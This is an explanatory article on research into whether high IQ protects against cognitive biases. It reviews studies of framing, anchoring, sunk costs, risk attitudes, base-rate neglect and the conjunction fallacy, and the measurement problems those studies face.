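# High IQ and good judgement: the evidence on cognitive biases among intelligent people

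## What IQ tests measure and what counts as poor judgement

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a standard of judgement such as logic, probability theory or consistent choice. Psychologists have described many of them since the early 1970s. People choose differently between the same two options when the wording changes, judge how likely something is without considering how common it is, and are less critical of evidence that favours their own side. People with high IQ scores show these biases too, and how much less they show them varies considerably from one bias to another. This pattern has contributed to a long dispute over whether IQ tests leave out an important part of good thinking.

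### IQ, general intelligence and the SAT

An IQ (intelligence quotient) is a score on a standardised set of mental tests, which may include vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and puzzles about abstract patterns. The name is a relic. Early testers divided a child's "mental age" (the age at which an average child passes the same items) by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. Modern testers compare people with each other instead. They take a person's raw score, subtract the population average and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around that average. The result, z, becomes an IQ by a simple formula:

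IQ = 100 + 15z

The average score on an IQ test is 100, and a score one standard deviation above average is 115. Test makers fit the scores to a bell curve, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 per cent score above 130. An IQ is therefore a person's standing relative to other people rather than a measured amount, such as a weight in kilograms.

The case for summarising such different tests with one number goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects seemed unrelated. The same holds for nearly all mental tests. Spearman attributed this to a general factor, g, which affects performance on every test, alongside abilities specific to each one. Statisticians estimate g from a battery of tests as the single underlying variable that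 best accounts for the correlations between the scores, and an IQ score is an estimate of g.

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 when scores on the two tests rise together and each exactly predicts the other, 0 when high scorers on one do no better than anyone else on the other, and negative when high scores on one go with low scores on the other. Squaring r gives the share of variance that the two measures have in common. With a correlation of .50, they share a quarter of their variance, and the remaining three quarters comes from something else.

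Few studies of bias use a full IQ test, because it takes too long. Many recruit university students, and American students often have an SAT score on file. Frey and Detterman (2004), in *Scholastic Assessment or g*, checked how well the SAT can stand in for an intelligence test. They used data from a national survey of young Americans, 917 of whom had taken both the SAT and a battery of ten tests used by the US armed forces. They extracted g from the military battery, and it correlated .82 with the SAT, so the two share about two thirds of their variance. By their equation, an SAT total of 1,000 (on the scale in use before 1994) corresponds to an IQ of about 119, with a typical error of about 6 points.

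In a second study, Frey and Detterman gave 104 students at a private university the Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns. The correlation with the SAT was weaker than in their first study, at .48, or 23 per cent of shared variance. One reason is that these students' SAT scores varied less, with a mean of 1372 and a standard deviation of 119, compared with 854 and 226 in the survey group. When people in a sample have similar ability, chance has more influence on their ranking and correlations shrink, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. After correcting for it, Frey and Detterman estimated the correlation at .72. Frey's 2019 review, *What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn*, covers later work that found correlations between the SAT and intelligence of roughly .5 to .9, depending on the sample and on how the researchers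 defined intelligence. Test anxiety and confidence also affect SAT scores, though less than intelligence does.

The SAT is a decent substitute for an IQ test, and the bigger concern is who takes part in the studies. A correlation between SAT scores and a bias among students at a selective university will usually understate the correlation in the general population. Studies that recruit outside universities often use a short reasoning or vocabulary test instead and report the result as "cognitive ability". Short tests measure people less consistently than long ones, which also pulls correlations towards zero.

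### Rationality and its standards

Much of the vocabulary of this subject comes from two psychologists, Keith Stanovich of the University of Toronto and Richard West of James Madison University. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) distinguish two kinds of rationality. Epistemic rationality means holding beliefs that fit the available evidence. Instrumental rationality means taking the actions that best serve one's goals, given what one believes. A person can be rational in one way but not the other. A patient who wants to get well and takes a useless remedy, convinced that it works, is acting sensibly on a bad belief. Another patient may know which drug works and want very much to recover, but still not take it.

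Experimenters can rarely watch a stranger pursue goals over a lifetime, so they mostly test whether people's judgements and choices obey certain rules of consistency and coherence. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) calls this the axiomatic approach, in which people are rational to the extent that they obey these rules. One practical argument for consistency is that inconsistent preferences can lose a person money. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a little each time to swap what they have for what they prefer. After three swaps they have the item they started with and less money.

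Some of the rules come from logic. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is a valid argument with a false conclusion, and anyone who calls it invalid is relying on a belief about whales instead of checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Other rules come from probability and statistics. In *Rational and Irrational Thought* (2009), an article for Scientific American, Stanovich describes a medical trial in which 200 treated patients improved and 75 did not, while 50 untreated patients improved and 15 did not. The improvement rate was 73 per cent with treatment and 77 per cent without it, so the trial gives no sign of a benefit, yet most people conclude that the treatment worked. Under the theory of rational choice, a preference between two options should also stay the same when the words that describe them change.

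An error has to be systematic to count as a bias. Errors from misreading a line or losing one's place vary in direction and tend to cancel out over a large group, whereas a bias pushes most people's answers the same way.

Whether an answer is an error depends on the standard, and some of the standards are disputed. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer have argued, on somewhat different grounds, that experimenters often fault people for breaking a rule that does not apply to the problem. Other critics think that people give a sensible answer to a slightly different question from the one the experimenter had in mind. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky proposed that if a principle really applies to a problem, people should come to accept it as they understand the problem better. By that reasoning, the textbook answer gains support when people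 with higher ability scores are more likely to give it. Slovic and Tversky's own test went against the textbook answer. They gave people arguments for and against the independence axiom, which holds that an outcome common to both options should not affect the choice, and people found the case against it at least as convincing.

If researchers keep a standard partly because intelligent people meet it, the choice of standard creates some of the link between intelligence and "rationality". This probably matters little for the rules of arithmetic or logic, which have other support, but it matters more when the right reading of the question is in doubt.

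Explanations of bias usually start from a distinction between two types of thinking. Type 1 thinking is automatic and makes no demands on working memory, the small mental workspace in which people hold and manipulate information. Type 2 thinking needs that workspace, and people use it to reason about suppositions while keeping them separate from their actual beliefs, which is called decoupling. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, prefer an account in which Type 1 thinking produces a default response, which stands unless Type 2 thinking intervenes. A driver who means to stop at a shop on the way home but drives straight home out of habit has followed the default. Type 1 thinking is typically fast and Type 2 typically slow, but Evans and Stanovich do not treat speed as part of the definition. They have also given up the popular labels "System 1" and "System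 2", because these suggest two particular systems in the brain. They reject the idea that Type 1 thinking is always to blame for bias, because it often gives the right answer and slow reasoning can give a wrong one. Critics such as Gigerenzer and Arie Kruglanski doubt that there are two types and think a single kind of rule-based process can explain the findings.

### Two ways to run the experiment

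The design of an experiment has a large effect on whether intelligence appears to help. Stanovich's article gives an example from a study with West. They told one group of Americans that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban its sale. They told a different group of Americans that the Ford Explorer had the same record, and asked whether Germany should ban its sale. In the first group, 78.4 per cent supported a ban, compared with 51.4 per cent in the second.

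This is a between-subjects design, in which each person sees only one version, so the bias appears only as a difference between the two groups' answers. No single answer was wrong, since a person may reasonably favour or oppose banning a dangerous car, and participants could not try to be consistent across versions because they did not know there was a second one. To find out whether intelligence reduces the bias, the researchers have to check whether the difference is smaller among high scorers than among low scorers.

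In a within-subjects design, the same people would answer both questions. Researchers could then use the difference between each person's two answers as a bias score and correlate it directly with IQ. But seeing both questions can also reveal what is being tested. Someone who has just voted to ban the German car may notice that the Ford Explorer is the same case with the countries swapped, and good reasoners might be expected to notice this and act on it. Stanovich and West report that several classic biases are "quite independent of intelligence" in between-subjects experiments, a conclusion that rests largely on the seven studies in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008). Which design is the better guide depends on the situation. People face most everyday decisions in a single version, though they do sometimes see both sides of a comparison.

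### Dysrationalia and three separate questions

The modern study of biases began in the early 1970s, when experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's judgements under uncertainty depart from the rules of probability in regular ways. Kahneman received the Nobel Prize in economics for this work in 2002, six years after Tversky's death. Most of the early debate was about the typical person's answers and paid little attention to the minority who got them right. Stanovich told Popular Science, in *Why the smartest people can make the dumbest mistakes*, that he had aimed to "jolt the field" into noticing differences between individuals.

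In *Dysrationalia*, Stanovich (1993) introduced the title word for a proposed disability, modelled on dyslexia, in which someone of adequate intelligence is unable to think and behave rationally. His argument was partly about definitions. Specialists at the time often diagnosed a learning disability from a gap between a child's IQ and the child's achievement in some area, such as reading. Which gaps can exist then depends on which skills the IQ test includes. Stanovich argued that IQ tests sample only a small part of mental life, so there may be disabilities that nobody has named, and irrationality in intelligent people would qualify as one.

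Kenneth Kavale, a researcher in special education, replied that dysrationalia looked more like a thinking disorder than a learning disability, because it does not directly harm performance at school. The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that the idea came with no theory of how people become dysrational and no way to measure it. He also feared that it would become a label for people whose beliefs the labeller rejects. One of Stanovich's examples was a survey of Canadian members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQ scores, in which 44 per cent believed in astrology and 56 per cent in extraterrestrial visitors. Sternberg pointed out that nobody had conclusively disproved these beliefs. Stanovich answered that what matters is how people weigh the evidence for a belief, whatever the belief is, and that people can misuse the concept of intelligence just as easily.

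Stanovich's argument is stronger in principle, but the survey is weak evidence. It recorded what people believed but not how they came to believe it, and without a matching figure for people of average IQ, it cannot show whether high intelligence made such beliefs rarer. Sternberg's demand for a measure was fair, and much of the later research has been an attempt to develop one.

That research has to separate three questions that people often confuse. One is whether a high IQ guarantees freedom from bias. It does not, because many intelligent people make biased judgements. Stanovich and West cite the large numbers of students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT who get a simple trick question about prices wrong.

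Stanovich and West give correlations of about .20 to .35 between IQ and performance on many tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning, which is 4 to 12 per cent of shared variance. Squaring a correlation in this way tends to make a modest relationship look smaller than it is. If the correlation is .30 and scores on both measures are bell-shaped, the average person with an IQ of 130 would do better on the reasoning task than about 73 per cent of the population. About six in ten people in the upper half for IQ would also be in the upper half on the task, compared with five in ten by chance. That is a real advantage, but many intelligent people would still reason worse than the average person.

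A modest correlation between rational thinking and intelligence does not settle whether they are separate abilities. The tests inside an IQ battery do not correlate perfectly with each other, yet psychologists still treat them as measures of one general factor. A low correlation may also come from a noisy test or a narrow sample. Stanovich's side therefore relies on a theory of the mind as well as on correlations. Stanovich and Toplak describe intelligence as capacity, such as the size of working memory and the speed of processing. They argue that rational thinking also draws on thinking dispositions, such as a habit of looking for opposing evidence before making up one's mind, which would make rationality the broader of the two. To test this, researchers need a measure of rational thinking about as good as existing intelligence tests. In 2014, two decades after the word dysrationalia appeared,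 Stanovich and West were still building their first prototype of one.

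## Framing, anchoring and other biases in choice

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group chose between the same programmes, described by the number of deaths. Under programme A 400 people would die, while programme B offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In the first group 72 per cent chose programme A, compared with 22 per cent in the second.

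Both groups had the same options, because saving 200 people out of 600 means that the other 400 die. The two programmes also save the same number of people on average, since a third of 600 is 200. A cautious person could reasonably pick the certain option in both versions, and a gambler the risky one, but neither has a reason to switch when the wording changes. Psychologists call this switch a framing effect.

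Tversky and Kahneman explained this effect with prospect theory, their account of how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the wording moves that point. "Saved" suggests a reference point at which everyone dies, and "will die" suggests one at which everyone lives. Each further life counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, which favours the certain gain. Losing 600 feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, which favours the gamble.

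The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the switch is not an error, because people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Programme A would then be the better choice in the first version and the worse one in the second. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, told participants that every number was exact and still found large framing effects, which counts against Mandel's explanation.

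### Four more biases

Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 per cent after a 10 and 45 per cent after a 65. Making people try harder does little to reduce anchoring. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested 1,236 college students in Nairobi on anchoring and three other biases, with no payment for accuracy, ordinary payments or very large ones. The largest payments lengthened response times by 40 per cent but improved answers only slightly or not at all.

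The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to let money or effort that can't be recovered influence a decision about the future. Someone who has bought two ski trips for the same weekend may go on the more expensive one even though they expect to enjoy the cheaper one more. The money is gone either way, so only which trip would be better should matter.

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out. People rate a surgeon's decision to operate as worse when the patient dies than when the patient lives, even if they know the information and the odds were the same. Omission bias means preferring a harm caused by inaction to a smaller harm caused by action. Some people would refuse a vaccine that kills a few children even though the disease it prevents would kill more.

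### Stanovich and West's seven studies

Stanovich and West (2008) tested these biases and several others on university students, using SAT scores to measure ability. In most of the tests, each student saw only one version of a problem, so the researchers compared the size of each bias in students with higher and lower SAT scores. If, say, 30 per cent of high scorers chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 65 per cent when they read about deaths, the framing effect in that group would be 35 percentage points. A clearly wider gap among low scorers would suggest that intelligence protects against framing.

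Stanovich and West found that cognitive ability was unrelated to most of the biases they tested, including framing, anchoring, the sunk-cost effect, outcome bias and omission bias. Students with higher SAT scores showed a slightly larger framing effect, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The same held for base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy, myside bias and three less well-known biases. "Less is more" effects occur when people value an option more highly after the experimenter makes it worse. For example, people rate a 7-in-36 chance of winning $9 as more attractive if they lose 5 cents on the other 29 outcomes than if they lose nothing, apparently because the tiny loss makes $9 look large. Affect biases occur when a general liking or dislike influences a judgement that should rest on facts, such as how risky a technology is. Certainty effects occur when people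 give a sure outcome more weight than they should under rational choice theory.

In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found four biases that students of higher ability did tend to avoid:

- Denominator neglect, in which people prefer 9 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10, because nine sounds like more than one.
- Probability matching. If a light is red 70 per cent of the time and green 30 per cent, many people guess red on about 70 per cent of trials. They are then right on 58 per cent of trials (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), whereas someone who always guesses red is right on 70 per cent.
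- Belief bias, as with the argument about walking whales.
- Matching bias on the four-card selection task. People see four cards and a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", and have to pick the cards that could show the rule to be false. Many choose the cards that the rule mentions, a vowel and an even number, when they should choose the vowel and the odd number.

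Unlike a single answer to the disease problem, each person's answer on these four tasks can be right or wrong.

The eleven null results are good evidence that intelligence does not remove these biases, but weaker evidence that it has no effect on them. University students cover a limited range of ability, which shrinks any correlation. A study also needs about four times as many people to detect a difference between high and low scorers as to detect a framing effect of the same size. When researchers split a sample in half and subtract one half's framing effect from the other's, each effect is estimated from half as many people and the result carries the error of both, so its margin of error is twice as wide as that of the framing effect in the whole sample.

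The sunk-cost result in particular may not be general. Economists have since found that acquired knowledge predicts sunk-cost behaviour, as do scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a short set of problems that each suggest a quick wrong answer. People can also learn to avoid the sunk-cost error. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, 2026) describes a field experiment in which a class on five rules of reasoning, including one about sunk costs, reduced violations of the rules for at least 16 months after the class ended.

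### When people see both versions

Bogdanov, Corbin and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research in *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect* and found that people of higher ability had shown a smaller framing effect on risky choices only in within-subjects studies. Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues reported one such result in 2007, in a study of how well adults make decisions.

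Even then the advantage is modest and does not always appear. In work Stanovich and West published in 1998, students of higher ability were clearly more consistent on the disease problem but only slightly more so on other framing problems. Studies by the psychologist Maggie Toplak with West and Stanovich have also had mixed results. According to the review *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, one found that verbal and non-verbal intelligence were the only significant predictors of resistance to framing, but Bogdanov and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Toplak's group that found no significant link.

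A willingness to think hard does not seem to help much either, at least when people see only one version of the problem. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one with 190 undergraduates and the other with 316 online workers. Both used a problem modelled on the disease problem and several measures of how reflectively people tend to think. None of the measures predicted who would follow the frame. After allowing for earlier studies that did find an effect of thinking style, the paper estimates that the true effect is between very small and small.

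Skill with numbers may matter more when the frame is a simple description with no gamble involved. Ellen Peters and colleagues found that less numerate people were more affected by whether a performance was described in positive or negative terms, even after controlling for self-reported SAT scores. A numerate person can easily convert 80 per cent correct into 20 per cent incorrect and so consider both descriptions.

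### Does a better memory make framing worse?

Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010), in *Memory reflected in our decisions*, measured the working memory capacity of 86 undergraduates at Appalachian State University. Working memory capacity is strongly related to general intelligence. The students repeatedly checked whether a sum such as 2/1 + 6 = 7 was correct and then saw a letter to remember. After two to seven of these pairs, they had to recall the letters in order. Each student then read one version of the disease problem and rated their preference from 1 (definitely programme A) to 7 (definitely programme B).

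The framing effect increased with memory capacity. For students one standard deviation above the mean, the statistical model predicted an average rating of 3.06 when the problem described lives saved and 4.80 when it described deaths. For students one standard deviation below, it predicted 4.81 and 3.67, so the effect was reversed. The interaction was statistically significant (p = .023), meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about 2 times in 100 if memory capacity made no difference.

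One explanation comes from fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed. It holds that people store both the exact figures and a simple gist, and mostly choose by the gist. In the first version of the disease problem, the gist is a choice between saving some people and perhaps saving none, so the certain option looks better. In the second, it is a choice between some people dying and perhaps nobody dying, so the gamble looks better. The exact figures give no reason to prefer either option. On this theory, relying on gist is a sign of mature thinking, and young children show little or no framing effect because they attend to the numbers. Corbin and colleagues suggested that people with more memory capacity build a richer picture of the problem and so depend more on its gist.

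A sample of 86 is very small for a claim like this, with only about 43 people reading each version. Bogdanov and colleagues estimated that the study had a 59 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it reported, if that effect was real. Significant results from studies with so little power are often false or exaggerated. The reversed framing effect among low-memory students should also have raised doubts, since it is hard to see why a poor memory would make people prefer to gamble when outcomes are described as lives saved and play safe when they are described as deaths.

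Jonathan Corbin and Todd McElroy joined Bogdanov and colleagues in a preregistered test of the finding. The team recruited North American adults online, with an average age of 43, and had 425 after removing people who already knew the problems and a few others. The frame strongly affected answers to the disease problem, moving the average rating by 1.36 points, but the effect was no larger among people with better memories (p = .89). The result was the same with three memory tests and six problems about human lives. In a separate analysis, the evidence favoured no link between memory and framing over a link by at least three to one.

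The new study does not rule out a small link between memory capacity and the framing effect. Within its margin of error, the effect could rise or fall by roughly 0.4 points with each standard deviation of memory capacity, far less than the rise of about 1.4 points in the 2010 study. In a 2013 thesis, Corbin found the link again among 161 people, but only in those with poor numeracy, and it disappeared when he combined people's choices with their confidence. Bogdanov and colleagues calculate that a fair test of the numeracy idea would need about 1,600 participants.

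### Accountants and the Cognitive Reflection Test

Reyna and colleagues tested for framing effects in 648 college students and 259 certified public accountants. The accountants might be expected to resist framing, since they work with figures, have studied the mathematics of rational choice and had on average 11 years of experience. Each person answered one problem about gains and one about losses. One problem was about a disease and the other about a business, which made it hard to notice that the frames were being compared. Everyone also took a three-question CRT.

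The accountants were more willing to gamble than the students, but framing changed both groups' choices by almost the same amount. Among students, 30 per cent chose the risky option when the outcomes were framed as gains and 65 per cent when they were framed as losses. Among accountants, the figures were 42 and 78 per cent. In both groups the framing effect was slightly smaller on the business problem than on the disease problem, but the difference was no larger for the accountants, so their expertise gave them no extra protection. The next table gives the percentage who chose the risky option at each CRT score.

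| Correct CRT answers | Students: gains | Students: losses | Gap | Accountants: gains | Accountants: losses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.7 | 52.3 | 18.6 | 47.5 | 80.4 | 32.9 |
| 1 | 29.7 | 67.9 | 38.2 | 48.2 | 78.5 | 30.3 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 65.8 | 35.5 | 24.9 | 81.2 | 56.3 |
| 3 | 24.5 | 68.1 | 43.6 | 49.6 | 74.5 | 24.9 |

Among students, the framing effect was more than twice as large for those who got every CRT question right as for those who got none right. The accountants showed no steady trend, and their figures were erratic, with an average of fewer than 60 people at each score. Across the two groups, the link between CRT score and framing just missed significance for choices alone (p = .062) but was significant when the researchers combined choices with confidence (p = .029). Reyna has a stake in fuzzy-trace theory, and the CRT is not an IQ test, so the rise among students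 needs independent confirmation. The clearer result is that framing effects were significant at every CRT score in both groups.

The same participants also faced the Allais paradox, a classic certainty effect. In the first choice they could take $1 million for certain or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second they could take an 11 per cent chance of $1 million or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so under the independence axiom a person should take the safer option in both choices or the riskier option in both.

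The share of students who took the riskier option rose from 54 per cent in the first choice to 90 per cent in the second, and the share of accountants from 55 to 85 per cent. High CRT scorers chose the riskier option more often in both, which is sensible if the aim is to win the most money on average, since the first gamble is worth an average of $1.39 million against a certain $1 million. But their share rose by about as much between the two choices as everyone else's, so they were no more consistent. It is less clear here than in the disease problem that they should have been consistent, because Slovic and Tversky's participants were not persuaded by the arguments for the independence axiom.

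### Clever people and risk

Lilleholt (2019), in *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*, pooled 97 studies of gambles with only gains, covering about 90,000 people, and found that people with higher cognitive ability were slightly less averse to risk. Lilleholt found no link in 41 studies of gambles that mixed gains with losses, or in 12 studies of gambles with only losses.

Mistakes may explain part of the small link for gains. A researcher might offer a series of choices between a fixed sum and a coin toss for $100, which is worth $50 on average. If the eight fixed sums run from $10 to $45, a person who wants to win as much as possible on average and makes no mistakes will always take the coin toss. Someone with the same aim who makes two mistakes will take the fixed sum twice, and the researcher will record a mild dislike of risk. If the fixed sums instead run from $55 to $90, the first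 person will always take the fixed sum, while the second, again making two mistakes, will take the coin toss twice and appear to like gambling.

If people with lower test scores make more mistakes, the apparent link between intelligence and attitudes to risk will depend on which answers a task offers. Ola Andersson and colleagues showed this in 2016. People of lower ability looked more risk-averse than others when 80 per cent of the possible answers counted as risk-averse, but less risk-averse than others when 50 per cent did. Mechera‑Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, then combined 62 results from 30 studies. They found no credible link between ability and risk aversion, and concluded that earlier correlations came from tasks in which errors look like preferences.

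The two meta-analyses do not fully agree. Lilleholt also recorded how many of the possible answers in each task counted as risk-averse, and did not find that this consistently changed the results. But the explanation from errors has better experimental support, and it predicts that different studies will find links in opposite directions, as they do. There is also direct evidence that ability improves the quality of risky choices. Edward Cokely and Colleen Kelley gave people 40 choices, such as $150 for certain or a 5 per cent chance of $2,000. Those with greater working memory capacity more often took the option worth more on average (here the $150, since the gamble is worth $100).

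Careless answers can also distort framing research, in opposite directions depending on the design. Wording doesn't affect people who answer at random, so in a between-subjects study a group with many random answers will show a small framing effect and look less biased than it is. In a within-subjects study, random answers make a person inconsistent, and that person will look more biased if researchers count any difference between the two answers as bias. Such answers could contribute both to the null results in between-subjects studies and to the modest advantage of intelligent people in within-subjects studies.

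Random answering might also explain why the students who got no CRT question right showed the smallest framing effect in Reyna and colleagues' study. However, CRT scores were unrelated to people's confidence in their answers to the framing problems, and the average confidence rating was above 3 on a scale where 1 meant a guess. People who answer at random do not always admit it, though, so a better check would be to give the same people the same version twice and see how often their answers change.

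## Base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy

Unlike in a framing problem, a single answer to a probability problem can be wrong, because it can break the laws of probability. Base-rate neglect is judging how likely something is without considering how common it is in general. The conjunction fallacy is rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. Intelligent people make both errors. Whether they make them less often than other people depends on the problem, and on one type of problem they do worse.

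### Bayes' rule

Imagine 1 per cent of people in a city have skin cancer. A test gives a positive result for 99.5 per cent of people with the disease and 0.5 per cent of people without it. Maria tests positive. The chance that she has skin cancer is about 67 per cent, but many people put it at 99.5 per cent.

Out of 100,000 people, 1,000 have skin cancer, and 995 of them test positive. Of the 99,000 who do not have it, 495 (0.5 per cent) also test positive. So 995 of the 1,490 people who test positive, or 67 per cent, have the disease. The figure of 99.5 per cent is the chance that a person with skin cancer tests positive, but Maria needs the chance that a person who tests positive has skin cancer.

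Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is the general form of this calculation. Let H be a hypothesis (Maria has skin cancer), D the evidence (her positive test) and P(D|H) the probability of D if H is true. Then:

P(H|D) = P(H) × P(D|H) ÷ [P(H) × P(D|H) + P(not H) × P(D|not H)]

For Maria this is 0.01 × 0.995 ÷ (0.01 × 0.995 + 0.99 × 0.005) = 0.00995 ÷ 0.0149 ≈ 0.67. The base rate, P(H), is the 1 per cent of people who have the disease, whatever their test result.

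The calculation is easier with odds. Before the test, the odds that Maria had skin cancer were 1 to 99. A positive result is 199 times as common among people with the disease as among people without it (99.5 ÷ 0.5), so the odds after the test are 199 to 99, or about 2 to 1. If the disease were ten times rarer, her chance of having it after a positive result would be only 17 per cent.

Experts make this mistake as well. Doctors expect a much higher figure than the correct one in problems of this kind, and most AIDS counsellors wrongly believe that a positive HIV test makes infection certain (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021, *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*).

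### Jo and Linda

Other base-rate problems replace the test result with a stereotype. In one, a researcher picks one person at random from a study of 4 men and 996 women. Jo is 23, is finishing a degree in engineering, and likes to go out with friends on Friday nights, listen to loud music and drink beer. Most people think Jo is more likely to be a man. But the odds before anyone reads the description are 249 to 1 that Jo is a woman, so "man" is the better answer only if the description fits men more than 249 times as often as it fits women.

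The best-known conjunction problem is about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Between 80 and 90 per cent of people chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

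Tversky and Kahneman attributed both errors to the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people replace a question about probability with an easier one about resemblance. Jo resembles a typical young man more than a typical young woman, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

### Where intelligence helps

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave such problems to 331 people aged 18 to 35. Some were students at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the rest came from the Atlanta area. About half had some college education, so the sample covered a wider range of ability than most studies in this field.

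The stereotype test had six problems like Jo's. Only 38 per cent of people got the Jo problem right, and the average person got about two of the six right. In five similar problems where the stereotype and the base rate pointed to the same group, between 85 and 95 per cent gave the right answer, so most people evidently understood the question. The conjunction test had seven problems, including Linda's, which a quarter of people got right. The average score was 2.3, well below the 3.5 expected from tossing a coin.

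Burgoyne and colleagues found that scores on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns, correlated .33 with the stereotype test and .39 with the conjunction test, which is sizeable for such short tests. Stanovich and West found no such links in their between-subjects experiments, but Burgoyne and colleagues put the two statements about Linda side by side, so a good reasoner could notice that one includes the other.

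A disposition to check one's first answer also seems to help. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* mentions an earlier study in which people with low scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more prone to the conjunction fallacy and to conservatism, which means changing one's mind too little when new evidence arrives.

### Where abler people do worse

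Burgoyne and colleagues also set eight problems like Maria's and scored each person by how far their answers were, on average, from the correct ones. People with higher Raven's scores tended to give less accurate answers (a correlation of .32), as did people who did well on the conjunction and stereotype problems. Stanovich and West had found a similar reversal in 1998.

Burgoyne and colleagues' explanation is that some of the problems were unclear. In one, a casino installs software that recognises 99 per cent of known card counters, who make up 0.1 per cent of its visitors. The question was how likely it is that a person who sets off the alarm is a card counter. The official answer is 9 per cent, but that assumes the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of other visitors, a figure that was missing from the problem. The problem about Maria included the rate of false alarms, but it was worded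 as if it followed from the rate of correct detections, which might confuse a careful reader.

The scoring may also have disadvantaged people who understood half of the problem. For each problem, the table gives the right answer in per cent, the answer a person would give by ignoring the base rate, and how far the average participant was from the right answer.

| Problem | Right answer | Answer ignoring the base rate | Average distance from the right answer |
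|---|---|---|---|
| Witness to a cab accident | 41 | 80 | 29.2 |
| Depression among single people | 43 | 75 | 23.4 |
| Breathalyser | 2 | 95 | 56.9 |
| AIDS test | 3 | 85 | 48.6 |
| Skin cancer test | 67 | 99 | 38.8 |
| Spotting likely customers | 2 | 70 | 45.7 |
| Face recognition in a casino | 9 | 99 | 63.7 |
| Nut detector | 37 | 70 | 25.0 |

Someone who answered 50 per cent every time without reading the problems would be wrong by 29 points on average, while the typical participant was wrong by 41. Someone who considered the accuracy of the test but always ignored the base rate would be wrong by 59. If more able people more often consider the accuracy but not the base rate, they will have the worst scores. Burgoyne and colleagues found the same pattern with other ways of scoring, but any scoring method that rewards low answers will reward some people who reached them without using Bayes'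 rule.

In one of Stanovich and West's problems, AIDS affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test that never misses a case gives a false positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. A person who tests positive has just under a 2 per cent chance of having AIDS. Stanovich and West counted answers below 10 per cent as correct, but the students who gave them had lower ability scores than those who answered above 90 per cent. They were also the least likely to use statistics sensibly on other problems, such as one where a large survey of car owners should count for more than one friend's emotional story about a car. They had probably not used Bayes' rule, and some may have just repeated the small number in the problem.

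Stanovich and West then used a problem that required no arithmetic. They asked students to imagine a patient with a red rash on his fingers and to pick the facts a doctor would need to diagnose a disease called Digirosa. The right choices are the share of people who have Digirosa (the base rate), the share of those people who have a rash, and the share of people without Digirosa who have a rash. Only 13 per cent of students picked exactly these three. Students with higher SAT scores were more likely to ask how common the rash is in people without the disease, but no more likely to ask for the base rate.

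### Luxembourg's school students

In 2009 a research team in Luxembourg gave 2,643 students aged 16 to 18 several classic problems, a short reasoning test, and questions in mathematics and reading. Bruckmaier and colleagues report that 16 per cent of the students solved the Linda problem. Roughly 880 students tried a problem about an HIV test, with the figures given as percentages, and only 2 per cent of them got it right.

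Neither intelligence nor mathematical skill helped people solve these two problems. The correlations with intelligence were .03 for the Linda problem and −.02 for the HIV test problem, well below the range of .20 to .35 that Stanovich and West give for a group of reasoning tasks that includes Bayesian reasoning.

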